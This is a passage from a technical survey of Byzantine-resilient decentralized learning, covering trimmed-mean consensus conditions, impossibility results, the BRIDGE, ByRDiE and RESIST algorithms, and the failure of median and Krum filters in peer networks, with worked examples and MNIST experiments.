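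Sundaram and Gharesifard also give a proof that follows the honest spread $D^t$ directly. With $|H|$ honest nodes, slopes of at most $g_{\max}$, non-increasing step sizes and weights of at least $\eta$,

$$D^{t+|H|} \le \Big(1 - \frac{\eta^{|H|}}{2}\Big) D^t + 2|H|\,\rho(t)\, g_{\max}.$$

For three honest nodes and $\eta = 1/4$, the factor in brackets shrinks the bound on the spread by less than 1% every three rounds. The bound is enough to prove consensus but is a poor estimate of its speed, since the spread in the example halves every round.

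### What the network must satisfy

In the example, D's low values stopped A and B from using C's model, although the links from C were working. A reduced graph describes what such an attack can leave. It is the graph that remains after removing the Byzantine nodes and their links, and then up to $b$ more incoming links at each honest node. A source component is a set of nodes that each have a directed path to every other node. In the example, A and B form the source component because C uses their models and they do not use C's.

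Su and Vaidya build on a theorem that algorithms of this kind can guarantee consensus if and only if every reduced graph has a source component. If any reduced graph lacks one, the attacker might split the honest nodes into groups with no common influence.

The condition in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) applies to every partition of the nodes into sets $F$, $L$, $C$ and $R$, where $F$ has at most $b$ members and $L$ and $R$ are not empty. For each such partition, either some node in $L$ must have at least $b + 1$ incoming links from $C \cup R$, or some node in $R$ must have at least $b + 1$ from $L \cup C$.

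To see why, suppose a partition violates this condition. Let the nodes in $L$ hold 0, those in $R$ hold 10 and those in $C$ hold values in between. The nodes in $F$ are Byzantine and send −1 to $L$ and 11 to $R$. A node in $L$ then receives at most $b$ values below 0 and at most $b$ above. Either group could come from Byzantine nodes, so the node must remain at 0 to be sure of staying within the honest range. The nodes in $R$ remain at 10 for the same reason, so the two sets never agree.

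This can happen without any Byzantine nodes. Suppose four nodes hold 0 and four hold 10, and each node receives values from the other three in its group and from one node in the other group. With $b = 1$, a node holding 0 receives 0, 0, 0 and 10, drops the 10, and stays at 0. The network has eight nodes with four incoming links each, so it meets two simpler requirements that Vaidya and colleagues derive: more than $3b$ nodes in total and at least $2b + 1$ incoming links per node. These requirements are necessary but not sufficient. A server using the trimmed mean needs only $M \ge 2b + 1$.

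The second part of *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012) connects the two formulations. If a partition violates the condition, removing the few links into $L$ and $R$ produces a reduced graph with more than one source component. The condition also implies that a source component must contain at least $b + 1$ nodes, because with only $b$, every other node could lose all its links from that component.

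Sundaram and Gharesifard use a related property. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two disjoint, non-empty sets of nodes, at least one set contains a node with at least $r$ neighbours outside its own set. A network is $(r, s)$-robust if, for any two such sets, either every node in one of the sets has at least $r$ neighbours outside its own set, or at least $s$ nodes in the two sets together do.

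| Byzantine nodes | Condition on the network | Status |
|---|---|---|
| At most $b$ in total, any messages | Every reduced graph has a source component | Necessary and sufficient |
| At most $b$ in total, same value to all neighbours | $(b+1, b+1)$-robust | Necessary and sufficient |
| At most $b$ among each honest node's neighbours, any messages | $(2b+1)$-robust | Sufficient |

### The average that no algorithm can be sure to minimise

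Ideally, the nodes would agree on the minimiser of the unweighted average of the honest losses. Su and Vaidya (2015) prove in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* that no algorithm can guarantee this for all convex losses if even one node may be Byzantine.

As with a server, the obstacle is that a Byzantine node can pass for an honest one with unusual data. Suppose three of four nodes have the loss $\frac12 w^2$ and the fourth appears to have $\frac12 (w - 8)^2$. The correct answer is 2 if the fourth node is honest and 0 if it is Byzantine. According to *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021), the impossibility also holds for vectors.

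Su and Vaidya therefore set a weaker goal. The nodes should agree on a minimiser of some weighted average of the honest losses,

$$\sum_{j \in H} \alpha_j F_j(w), \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_{j \in H} \alpha_j = 1,$$

where $F_j$ is node $j$'s average loss on its own samples. Some honest losses may still have no weight. In the last example, an algorithm that meets this goal must return 0 when the fourth node is Byzantine. It must then return 0 when that node is honest too, which ignores the node's loss completely. In general, no algorithm can guarantee non-zero weights for more than $|H| - b$ honest losses.

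### What the trimmed mean minimises instead

In the earlier example with nodes A, B, C and D, suppose the honest nodes A, B and C have the losses $\frac12 (w - c_j)^2$ with $c_j$ = 0, 6 and 12 respectively, on a bounded interval. The plain average of these losses has its minimum at 6. If D always sends a very low number, A and B average only with each other and settle at 3, which minimises the sum of their two losses. C keeps stepping towards 12, but its steps shrink and it follows the others to 3. If D always sends a very high number, all three settle at 9.

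The shift persists even though the spread of the honest models vanishes. Near 3, when the step size $\rho$ is small and changes slowly, A and C are about $18\rho$ apart. Trimming lowers the average of the honest models by $3\rho$ per round, and the gradient steps raise it by the same amount. Both effects shrink in proportion to $\rho$, so the models stay at 3. The filter's error must fall at least as fast as the step size to keep the models from drifting away, but it would have to fall faster for them to reach 6.

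Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that the honest models end up between the smallest and largest honest minimisers if the slopes are bounded and the step sizes go to zero but have an infinite sum. Above the largest minimiser, every honest slope is positive, so the gradient steps lower all the honest models, and the filter cannot raise the highest one.

The models may keep moving inside this interval. Sundaram and Gharesifard give an example with five nodes that all communicate with one another. Three honest nodes have the loss $w^2$, a fourth honest node has the loss $(w-9)^2$, and the fifth node is Byzantine. While the Byzantine node copies the first three, they discard the fourth node's model as too high, and the honest nodes' models move towards 0. The Byzantine node then sends a value above the fourth node's, so the first three discard that value and use the fourth node's model, which pulls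 their models upwards. The Byzantine node can make the honest nodes' models oscillate forever by switching back and forth, although the models remain in agreement.

Su and Vaidya prove a stronger result about the weights if they also assume that the slopes change smoothly and the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The honest models then approach the set of minimisers of weighted averages in which at least $b + 1$ honest losses have weights above a fixed positive number, though the models may still move within this set. For A, B, C and D, there are 27 reduced graphs, and the formula for this minimum weight gives $4^{-81}$, or about $10^{-49}$. This is so small that, in practice, the guarantee hardly rules out a single node's loss determining the result.

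Su and Vaidya get a much better bound if nodes send their gradients along with their models and trim both. With four nodes, two honest losses then have weights of at least 1/4. No algorithm could guarantee more than two here.

### When the unknown weights matter

If the honest nodes draw their data from one distribution, every $F_j$ approaches the same expected loss $F$ as $N$ grows. When $F$ is strongly convex, each honest minimiser lies within a distance of order $1/\sqrt N$ of the minimiser of $F$, up to a factor that grows slowly with the number of nodes. The minimiser of any weighted average of the honest $F_j$ lies between the smallest and largest honest minimisers. With enough samples, the unknown weights therefore have little effect, even if they keep changing.

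They still affect how much the nodes gain from cooperating. With 2,500 samples per node, a node training alone could achieve an error of $1/\sqrt N = 0.02$. The minimiser of the plain average of 16 honest losses would have an error of about 0.005. Even if the filter always gave equal weights to 12 of the 16 losses, an attacker who excluded the four with the largest minimisers would shift the result by about 0.008.

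With heterogeneous data, more samples do not remove the error, because the honest minimisers still differ. In the example with A, B and C, the result is 3 instead of 6 however many samples C has. If only C has data on some type of case, the final model may not reflect that data.

Sundaram and Gharesifard show that the damage also depends on the shape of the network. In one of their examples, three quarters of the nodes form a fully connected core. Each outer node is linked to three core nodes, and each core node has at most one outer neighbour. A limit of one Byzantine neighbour per honest node therefore allows all the outer nodes to be Byzantine. Suppose the core nodes' losses have their minimum at 0 and the outer nodes' at 8. An algorithm that always stays between the honest minimisers must then return 0, even when every node is honest and the average loss has its minimum at 2. In a fully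 connected network of 20 nodes with the same limit, the algorithm has to ignore only one node's loss, and the unavoidable error is 0.4. Computing the largest set of nodes that could all be Byzantine under such a limit is NP-hard.

Redundant data can remove the impossibility. In the second part of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, Su and Vaidya let each node's loss combine several input functions, so that no function belongs to one node alone. With enough overlap, the honest nodes can minimise the plain average of all the input functions. For machine learning, this would mean storing the same data on several nodes, which owners cannot do if they want to keep their data private.

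## ByRDiE and BRIDGE: trimmed mean of whole models

A node can filter vectors by trimming each coordinate separately. Within one coordinate, the result is still a weighted average of honest values, as it is for single numbers. But trimming keeps different neighbours' values in different coordinates, so the weights differ between coordinates and the whole vector need not be a weighted average of honest vectors.

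### Coordinates from different nodes

Suppose all nodes are honest and one of them receives (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) from three others. The coordinates of each vector add up to 1, so the coordinates of any weighted average also add up to 1. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which is not a weighted average of the three. The trimmed mean can also fail to be a weighted average. If $b = 1$ and the receiving node's own model is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the node drops a 1 and a 0 in each coordinate and averages the remaining 0 with its own ⅓. The result is (⅙, ⅙, ⅙), whose coordinates add up to ½.

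Each coordinate of the filtered vector still lies between the smallest and largest honest values, so the vector stays inside a box around the honest models. With many parameters, the diagonal of this box can be much longer than the distances between the models. For example, if 10,000 models each have 9,999 zeros and a single 1, with the 1 in a different position in each model, they lie about 1.4 apart, while the box around them has a diagonal of 100.

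### ByRDiE: one coordinate per round

Yang and Bajwa (2019) wrote in *BRIDGE* that they knew of only one algorithm that could train general vector models in a network with Byzantine nodes, their own ByRDiE. In each round of ByRDiE, all nodes update the same coordinate $k$, and they move to the next coordinate in the next round. Each node trims and averages the values of that coordinate, as it would for a one-parameter model, and takes a step against the $k$-th component of its own loss gradient.

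One pass over the model therefore takes $d$ rounds. In each round, every node computes all $d$ slopes of the gradient but uses only one. A classifier with 784 parameters, one for each pixel of a small image, needs 784 rounds per pass, and a neural network with 100,000 parameters needs 100,000. *BRIDGE* (Fang, Yang and Bajwa, 2019; revised 2022) reported that ByRDiE took thousands of times as long as BRIDGE to reach its final accuracy on handwritten digits.

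### BRIDGE-T line by line

BRIDGE updates all coordinates in a single round. It is a framework that accepts different screening rules, and BRIDGE-T is the version with the trimmed mean. Every honest node $j$ starts from some model $w_j^0$ and knows $b$ and the step sizes. In round $t$ it does the following:

1. It broadcasts its model $w_j^t$ and receives the models of its neighbours.
2. In each coordinate $k$, it drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest of the received values.
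3. It averages the remaining values with its own, which it never drops.
4. It subtracts $\rho(t)$ times the $k$-th slope of its own loss.

As a formula,

$$[w_j^{t+1}]_k = \frac{1}{|\mathcal N_j| - 2b + 1}\Big([w_j^t]_k + \sum_{i \in \mathcal K_{j,k}^t} [w_i^t]_k\Big) - \rho(t)\,[g_j(w_j^t)]_k,$$

where $\mathcal K_{j,k}^t$ is the set of neighbours whose values survive in coordinate $k$. The node computes its gradient at $w_j^t$, the model it held before filtering.

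For example, suppose $b = 1$ and a node with model (1, 4) receives (2, 6), (3, 1) and (0, 3) from its neighbours. It keeps the 2 from the first neighbour in the first coordinate and the 3 from the third neighbour in the second. Averaging these values with its own model gives (1.5, 3.5). If its gradient is (1, −2) and $\rho = 0.1$, its new model is (1.4, 3.7).

Each node needs at least $2b + 1$ neighbours, so that at least one received value remains after trimming. The filter starts afresh in every round and labels no node as Byzantine, so a node that malfunctions temporarily can take part again once it recovers. With $b = 0$, BRIDGE-T is ordinary DGD with equal weights.

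### The consensus vector

To analyse BRIDGE-T, Yang and Bajwa treat each coordinate as a one-parameter model. Let $\mathbf w_k^t$ contain the $k$-th coordinates of all honest models and $\mathbf g_k^t$ the corresponding slopes. After the proof has replaced the surviving false values by honest ones,

$$\mathbf w_k^{t+1} = Q_k^t\, \mathbf w_k^t - \rho(t)\, \mathbf g_k^t.$$

This is the update from the scalar case, except that each coordinate has its own matrix $Q_k^t$. In a sufficiently connected network, the honest models approach one another for the same reason as before.

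The next step is to represent them by a single vector. If the honest nodes took no more gradient steps from round $t$ on, while the filter applied the same matrices as in the actual run, their values in each coordinate $k$ would converge to a common number $v_k^t$. These numbers form the consensus vector $v^t$. No node computes $v^t$, and it depends on what the Byzantine nodes do later.

Filtering leaves this vector unchanged by definition, so only gradient steps can move it:

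$$v_k^{t+1} = v_k^t - \rho(t) \sum_{j \in H} \alpha_{k,j}^t\, [g_j(w_j^t)]_k.$$

The weights $\alpha_{k,j}^t$ are non-negative and sum to one in each coordinate, but they can differ between coordinates.

This deals with the main difficulty of parameter screening, which is that the filter adds a full-size error to each new model. When error is measured from $v^t$, the filter adds no such error and affects the result only through the weights and the distance between each node's model and $v^t$. That distance is of order $\sqrt d\,\rho(t)$, so the nodes reach consensus as the step size $\rho(t)$ goes to zero.

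### The four distances

The proof then compares BRIDGE-T with exact gradient descent on the expected loss $F$, whose minimiser is $w^*$. It defines two steps from $v^t$ that no node takes. The first follows the true gradient and leads to $x = v^t - \rho(t) \nabla F(v^t)$. The second combines the honest nodes' gradients with the weights $\alpha$, but evaluates them all at $v^t$, and leads to a point $u$. The points $w^*$, $x$, $u$, $v^{t+1}$ and $w_j^{t+1}$ form a chain with four links.

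| Distance | Reason for it | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$, from $w^*$ to $x$ | one exact step removes only part of the error | $(1 - \lambda\rho(t))\,\lVert v^t - w^* \rVert$ |
| $a_2$, from $x$ to $u$ | finite samples make the honest losses differ from $F$ | $\rho(t)\,C$ |
| $a_3$, from $u$ to $v^{t+1}$ | nodes compute gradients at their own models | of order $\rho(t)$ times the distance to consensus |
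| $a_4$, from $v^{t+1}$ to $w_j^{t+1}$ | the nodes do not yet fully agree | of order $\sqrt d\,\rho(t)$ |

Adding the first three gives

$$\lVert v^{t+1} - w^* \rVert \le (1 - \lambda\rho(t))\,\lVert v^t - w^* \rVert + \rho(t)\,C + a_3.$$

As the step size shrinks, $a_3$ falls as $\rho(t)^2$ and becomes negligible. The exact step then removes $\lambda\rho(t)$ times the current error, while the sampling error adds $\rho(t)\,C$. The distance settles at no more than $C/\lambda$, where these two effects balance. The bound for gradient screening at a server, $2\Delta/\lambda$, has the same form.

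With step sizes $\rho(t) = 1/(\lambda(t_0 + t))$, the other terms in the bound fall at a rate of $(\log t)/t$, but their constants are enormous because the proof's bound on the speed of agreement depends on the number of reduced graphs. Four fully connected nodes, one of them Byzantine, give 8 reduced graphs, one for each way to remove one remaining incoming link from each honest node. The formulas of Fang and colleagues then contain a factor of about $10^{18}$. The theorem shows that the error eventually falls but gives no useful estimate of how many rounds this takes.

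### How much the nodes gain from one another's data

The sampling error $C$ is of order

$$\lVert \alpha \rVert \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the most uneven set of weights in any coordinate and round. If one node has all the weight, $\lVert \alpha \rVert = 1$, and if $m$ nodes share it equally, $\lVert \alpha \rVert = 1/\sqrt m$. Leaving aside the dimension, the error thus lies between $1/\sqrt{MN}$, the rate of DGD without Byzantine nodes, and $1/\sqrt N$, the rate of a node that trains alone. For $M = 20$ and $N = 2{,}500$, this range runs from 0.0045 to 0.02.

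With 4 Byzantine nodes, even equal weights on all 16 honest nodes would give an error of 0.005. The error would be about 0.009 if five nodes shared the weight equally, and about 0.010 if one node had half the weight and the other 15 shared the rest equally. The theorem does not determine which of these values applies. In the same example, a server that trims gradients has a rate of 0.0085, which depends only on $M$, $N$ and $b$.

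These figures also treat the number of nodes as a constant. Byzantine nodes may see the data before choosing their messages, so the weights can depend on the data, and the proof has to cover all possible weights at once. In the full bound of Fang and colleagues, this requirement multiplies the squared error by a factor that grows with the number of honest nodes. For a one-parameter model, the factor cancels the gain from averaging, so the bound stays at order $1/\sqrt N$ however many nodes cooperate.

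The formula $\lVert \alpha \rVert/\sqrt N$ can underestimate the error. It gives 0.006 for equal weights on 12 of the 16 honest nodes, but as in the scalar case, the error can be about 0.008 if the attacker chooses which four to exclude.

### What the theorem assumes

The network must be connected enough that every reduced graph contains a source component of at least $b + 1$ nodes. Fang and colleagues say that how to test this efficiently is an open problem. In their experience, random networks often meet the condition if every node has more than $2b$ neighbours.

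The loss must be smooth with bounded gradients and, for the main theorem, strongly convex for every data point. A second theorem covers some non-convex losses. It assumes that $F$ is locally strongly convex around every point where its gradient is zero, which rules out saddle points. If the consensus vector starts close enough to one of these points, the honest models are guaranteed to approach it. The region of strong convexity has to be large, since its required size contains the same constants as the convergence bound.

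Finally, all nodes must draw their data from the same distribution. This assumption matters more for vectors than for single numbers. For example, suppose a fully connected network has honest nodes A, B and C, a Byzantine node D and $b = 1$. The model has two parameters, $p$ and $q$. The honest nodes' losses are all strongly convex and have their minimum at (0, 0). The table shows their slopes at (1, −1).

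| Node | Loss | Slope in $p$ | Slope in $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $\frac12(p + 2q)^2 + \frac12 q^2$ | −1 | −3 |
| B | $0.05\,(p^2 + q^2)$ | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | $\frac12(2p + q)^2 + \frac12 p^2$ | 3 | 1 |

Small steps against any fixed weighted average of these gradients lead to the minimum. But suppose the honest models are close together near (1, −1), and D sends a very high $p$ and a very low $q$ in every round. In each coordinate, the honest nodes drop D's value and the honest value at the opposite end. Node C has the lowest $p$ because of its steep slope, so A and B determine the result equally. Node A has the highest $q$, so B and C determine the result.

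The average slope is then $(-1 + 0.1)/2 = -0.45$ in $p$ and $(-0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.45$ in $q$. The honest models move towards larger $p$ and smaller $q$, away from the minimum that all three nodes share. The slopes grow in proportion to the distance from the minimum, so the models keep moving away, faster at each step.

This could not happen with a single parameter, because the trimmed mean keeps honest models from settling outside the range of the honest minimisers. Identically distributed data prevent it for vectors, because all honest losses approach the same $F$ as $N$ grows. The slopes for different parameters can then come from different nodes and still together approximate the gradient of $F$.

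### Tests on handwritten digits

In 2019, Yang and Bajwa spread 60,000 images of handwritten digits evenly over 100 nodes and linked each pair of nodes with probability one half. Ten nodes were Byzantine and broadcast random vectors. The honest nodes trained a linear classifier.

| Method | Byzantine nodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DGD | 0 | 89.8% |
| BRIDGE | 10 | 89.3% |
| ByRDiE | 10 | 89.2% |
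| Each node trains alone | – | 84.3% |
| DGD | 10 | 10.3% |

Unprotected DGD did about as well as guessing, and its nodes did not reach consensus. BRIDGE scored only half a percentage point below DGD in a network without Byzantine nodes, and 5 points above local training. So the honest nodes gained a good deal from cooperating, although the theorem does not guarantee a gain of any particular size.

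Yang and Bajwa also tested a small neural network, which their theory did not cover. Ten nodes held 500 images each, and the one Byzantine node sent random values resembling a network's starting weights. In this test, the nodes used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, and filtered after the local step instead of before it. Accuracy was 95.8% with filtering, 92.3% with local training and 10.3% without protection. Without a Byzantine node, it was 96.2%.

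However, random vectors are a weak attack, so these tests do not show how BRIDGE would fare against attackers who send models close to the honest ones but shifted steadily in one direction.

The version published in 2022 added tests in which the data differed between nodes. The 60,000 images were now split across 50 nodes. In the extreme case, each group of five nodes held all the images of a single digit. With zero or two Byzantine nodes, BRIDGE-T was as accurate as with evenly mixed data. With four, its accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points, as did the accuracy of an algorithm that Peng and Ling had designed for such data.

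Fang and colleagues attribute the drop to the worst case, in which all four Byzantine nodes were supposed to contribute the same digit, so 80% of that digit's images are missing. The filter may have made the drop larger, because only one honest node would still hold that digit, and a rule that drops the four highest and four lowest values can easily exclude a single unusual model. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images, so the 9-point loss is roughly what one would expect if the classifier did not learn one digit at all.

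In a milder case, each node held examples of two digits, and each digit's examples were split among ten nodes. Accuracy did not fall with two or four Byzantine nodes. No convergence theorem for BRIDGE-T covers either case, but the results suggest that BRIDGE-T can cope with heterogeneous data if enough honest nodes hold each kind of example, at least when the attackers send random vectors.

### RESIST: tampered links

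An attacker may control the links between nodes instead of the nodes. In this "man-in-the-middle" attack, every node follows the algorithm, but the attacker changes some messages on the way. *RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) allows up to $b$ tampered links into each node in every round. The attacker can choose different links each round and replace their messages with anything.

A Byzantine node is a special case of link tampering, since its neighbours could receive the same messages from an honest node whose outgoing links were always tampered with. But not all link tampering can be attributed to a fixed set of Byzantine nodes that leaves the others honest. In a fully connected network of 20 nodes, an attacker who tampers with one link into each node per round can attack every link within 19 rounds. A method that counts Byzantine nodes would have to count all 20, although each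 node receives only one false message per round.

This freedom requires a denser network. Every filtered graph left after removing $2b$ incoming links at each node must now contain a source component with more than one node. A fully connected network meets this condition if it has at least $4b + 1$ nodes, compared with $3b + 1$ if the nodes are Byzantine. With only four nodes and $b = 1$, for example, each node keeps one incoming link, so the network can split into two pairs, with the nodes in each pair receiving messages only from each other.

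RESIST uses the same trimmed mean as BRIDGE-T but repeats it before each gradient step. The nodes work in blocks of $J$ rounds. In the first $J - 1$ rounds, they exchange and filter their models, and in the last round, each node takes a gradient step without sending anything. The step size is constant, so with $J = 2$, RESIST is essentially BRIDGE-T with a fixed step size. A small difference from BRIDGE-T is that the RESIST algorithm, as listed, computes the gradient at the filtered model, although its analysis uses the gradient from before filtering, as BRIDGE-T does.

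Repeated filtering brings the models closer together before the gradient steps drive them apart again. It also reduces computation. With $J = 5$, a run of 100 rounds has 80 exchanges of models and 20 gradient steps, whereas BRIDGE-T would compute 80 gradients for the same 80 exchanges. The number of messages stays the same, so this matters mainly when gradients take a lot of computation.

### A faster rate with a remaining error

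For strongly convex losses, Fang and colleagues prove geometric convergence, meaning that each block multiplies the reducible part of the error by a constant factor below one. If this factor were 0.9, for example, 44 blocks would reduce that part to less than 1% of its initial size, and another 44 to less than 0.01%. Under a rate of $1/t$, each further reduction by a factor of 100 multiplies the total number of rounds by 100.

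With a fixed step size, an error remains when the honest nodes' losses differ. Every gradient step drives the models apart by about the same amount, so they end up close to one another and to the optimum, but they don't agree exactly or reach the optimum. The size of the error depends on the step size, the filter and the differences between the losses. The error disappears if all the local losses are identical, but a node could then find the same minimiser by training alone.

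If the nodes draw different samples from one distribution, their losses differ, but less so as $N$ grows. RESIST then has the same statistical rate as BRIDGE-T, between $1/\sqrt{MN}$ and $1/\sqrt N$. Geometric convergence also extends to losses that may be nonconvex but satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This condition requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a constant multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum. For other smooth losses, the gradient falls more slowly, again up to a remaining error.

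RedGraf, a 2025 framework by Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram, also includes a fixed-step trimmed mean for Byzantine nodes. Its theorem guarantees geometric convergence to a region whose radius is proportional to the spread of the honest minimisers. According to Fang and colleagues, with many parameters this theorem effectively requires a condition number (the ratio of a loss's largest curvature to its smallest) close to one. The example with $p$ and $q$ shows why some restriction is necessary. All three minimisers coincide there, so the guaranteed radius would be zero, yet the models move away. Node A's loss there has a condition number of about 34.

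The theory is less helpful for choosing $J$. The bound on how closely the models agree after one block applies only if $J$ exceeds one plus $M$ times the number of filtered graphs. A fully connected network of five nodes with $b = 1$ has $6^5 = 7{,}776$ filtered graphs, so $J$ would have to exceed 38,881. In experiments with images, a larger $J$ improved convergence, but only up to a value that depended on the problem.

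## Median, Krum and Bulyan applied to models

Fang and colleagues define three variants of BRIDGE besides BRIDGE-T. BRIDGE-M uses the coordinate-wise median, BRIDGE-K uses Krum, and BRIDGE-B uses a form of Bulyan. Their convergence proof covers only BRIDGE-T, and they note that each variant needs its own analysis.

In BRIDGE-M, a node includes its own model when it takes the median. In BRIDGE-K, it scores each neighbour's model by the sum of its distances to the $|\mathcal N_j| - b - 2$ nearest models. The node's own model is among those used to compute the scores, but the node cannot select it. In BRIDGE-B, the node uses Krum to select $|\mathcal N_j| - 2b$ neighbours and then applies the trimmed mean of BRIDGE-T to their models. All variants end the round with the same gradient step.

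The table shows how many neighbours each variant needs and how its computing time grows, where $n$ is the largest number of neighbours of any node.

| Variant | Fewest neighbours | $b = 1$ | $b = 4$ | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE-T | $2b + 1$ | 3 | 9 | $nd$ |
| BRIDGE-M | 1 | 1 | 1 | $nd$ |
| BRIDGE-K | $b + 3$ | 4 | 7 | $n^2 d$ |
| BRIDGE-B | $\max(4b, 3b + 2) + 1$ | 6 | 17 | $n^2 d$ |

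BRIDGE-M is the only variant that runs without knowing $b$.

A node that meets these minimums can carry out the rule but may still be unprotected. In BRIDGE-M, a node whose only neighbour is Byzantine moves halfway towards the false model in every round. With $b = 4$ and seven neighbours, BRIDGE-K scores each model by its distance to a single other model. If two Byzantine neighbours send the same false model, that model scores zero, and the node adopts it unless some honest models also coincide exactly. At a server, Krum would need eleven vectors to tolerate four Byzantine nodes.

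### Two groups that never agree

Yang and colleagues attributed the lack of proofs to the need for consensus, and a small constructed example illustrates why that need is a real obstacle for these rules. Eight honest nodes form two groups of four, one holding the value 0 and the other holding 1. Each node receives the values of the other three members of its group and of two nodes from the other group. There are no Byzantine nodes, but the algorithm allows for one, so $b = 1$. All gradients are zero, so only the filter can change a model.

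A node at 0 receives 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. BRIDGE-T drops one 0 and one 1, then averages the remaining 0, 0 and 1 with the node's own 0 to get 0.25. By symmetry, the nodes at 1 move to 0.75. The gap halves in every round, so the groups converge to the same value.

In BRIDGE-M, the same node takes the median of four 0s and two 1s, which is 0. In BRIDGE-K, it scores each model by its distance to the two nearest others. A model at 0 scores 0 and a model at 1 scores 1, so the node selects a model at 0. Under both rules, the groups stay at 0 and 1 forever.

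The network meets BRIDGE's connectivity condition, so it is not the cause of the problem. Removing one incoming link at each node leaves every node with four. A set of nodes that receives no links from outside must then have at least five members, and two such sets would need at least ten nodes, but the network has eight. Every reduced graph therefore has a source component of at least five nodes, more than the two that the condition requires.

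The trimmed mean works here because it drops only one value at each end, so one of the two values from the other group always remains. The median can ignore every value from the other group when the node receives more values from its own group, and Krum selects only one model. The consensus proof for BRIDGE-T requires each honest node to give some weight to enough honest neighbours, and neither the median nor Krum ensures this.

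The example also settles part of the problem that Yang and colleagues left open. The consensus theorem for BRIDGE-T assumes only the connectivity condition and losses whose gradients are bounded and change smoothly. Constant losses meet this requirement on gradients and give the zero gradients of the example, so the same assumptions cannot guarantee consensus for BRIDGE-M or BRIDGE-K.

BRIDGE-B cannot run in this network because it needs six neighbours when $b = 1$. It fails in a larger version with $b = 2$ and two groups of seven, where each node receives models from the other six members of its group and three nodes from the other group. A node at 0 uses Krum to select five of its nine neighbours. The first three selected are at 0, and the last two are decided by ties, so each may be at 0 or 1. The trimmed mean then drops the two highest and two lowest of the five, which removes any 1s,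 and the node stays at 0. BRIDGE-T would move the groups to 1/6 and 5/6.

Adding links does not help the median or Krum if a Byzantine node is present. Suppose all eight nodes of the first example hear one another and a ninth, Byzantine node, which sends 0 to the nodes at 0 and 1 to the nodes at 1. Each node at 0 then has five 0s, including its own, and four 1s, so the median and Krum both return 0. The nodes at 1 stay at 1 for the same reason, so one attacker can keep the groups apart indefinitely. Under BRIDGE-T, the groups move to 3/7 and 4/7, and the gap shrinks to a seventh of its previous size in every round.

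### What gradients change

The groups can stay apart even when the gradients are not zero everywhere. If the nodes at 0 have the loss $\frac12 w^2$ and those at 1 have $\frac12 (w-1)^2$, every node in the eight-node network starts at the minimum of its own loss. BRIDGE-M and BRIDGE-K leave both groups there, so each group learns only from its own data. BRIDGE-T with shrinking steps brings all eight nodes to 0.5, which minimises the average loss.

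When the nodes draw their data from the same distribution, their losses have nearly the same minimum. The gradient steps then move the models closer together even if the filter does not, and any remaining disagreement may be no larger than the sampling error. BRIDGE-M and BRIDGE-K can therefore do well in tests with evenly mixed data, and slight disagreement between the nodes may not show up in their average accuracy.

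*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2022) shows that a wide class of rules designed for servers can fail to bring peers to consensus, even without Byzantine nodes. It also shows that these rules can give honest nodes unequal influence. With suitably balanced averaging weights, each honest model has the same total influence on the network, so exchanging models does not change their average. Under Krum, many nodes may copy one model while none copy another. The average then moves towards the copied model, even if all nodes agree afterwards. Wu and colleagues prove that both problems increase the error that remains after long training.

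Wu and colleagues' 2022 experiment had ten honest and two Byzantine nodes, with each pair linked with probability 0.7. The data differed between nodes, and the attackers reversed the signs of their messages. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all performed poorly. Wu and colleagues' own rule, iterative outlier scissor, did best. A node using it computes a weighted average of its own model and its neighbours' models, then discards the neighbour's model farthest from that average. It repeats this with the remaining models until it has discarded one for each Byzantine neighbour it is assumed to have. In the eight-node example, this rule would move the groups to 0.2 and 0.8 in the first round.

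The trimmed mean can also fail when the network is too sparse, as in the earlier example with groups at 0 and 10. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) reports how far honest nodes remained from consensus under attack. The median and the trimmed mean performed identically, and both left large errors even in well-connected networks where the Byzantine nodes had little weight.

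In some networks, no rule can succeed. He et al. consider two fully connected groups, A and B, joined by a single link, with one Byzantine node linked to both groups. All nodes in A hold 0. In the first case, the nodes in B also hold 0, and the Byzantine node behaves towards A as if it were the link to another group that holds 1. In the second case, the nodes in B hold 1, and the Byzantine node imitates a link to a group that holds 0. The honest average is 0 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second, but the nodes in A receive the same messages in both, so they must be wrong by at least about 0.25 in one of them.

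### The same filters on gradients and on models

Yang and colleagues tested most of these rules both on gradients at a server and on models in a network. They ran each test with and without attackers and averaged the results over ten runs.

| | Gradients at a server | Models in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
| Learned model | Convolutional network, 122,410 parameters | Linear classifier, 7,840 parameters |
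| Nodes | 20 and a server | 20 |
| Byzantine nodes when attacked | 4 | 2 |
| Stated samples per node | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Links | Every node to the server | Each pair with probability ½, at least 9 neighbours per node |
| False values | Random, from 0 to 0.00001 in odd rounds and from 0 to 20 in even rounds | Random, from −1 to 0 |

The filters were set to tolerate four Byzantine nodes in the gradient test and two in the model test, even when no node attacked. Yang and colleagues used four attackers at the server because Bulyan cannot tolerate five among 20 nodes.

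In the gradient test, all the filters did worse than plain averaging when there was no attack. The median and Krum lost the most accuracy, while Bulyan and the trimmed mean lost little. Under attack, plain averaging failed completely. Among the filters, the median did worst, followed by the trimmed mean and then Krum. Bulyan was among the most stable, as was Zeno, which needs an independent estimate of the true gradient.

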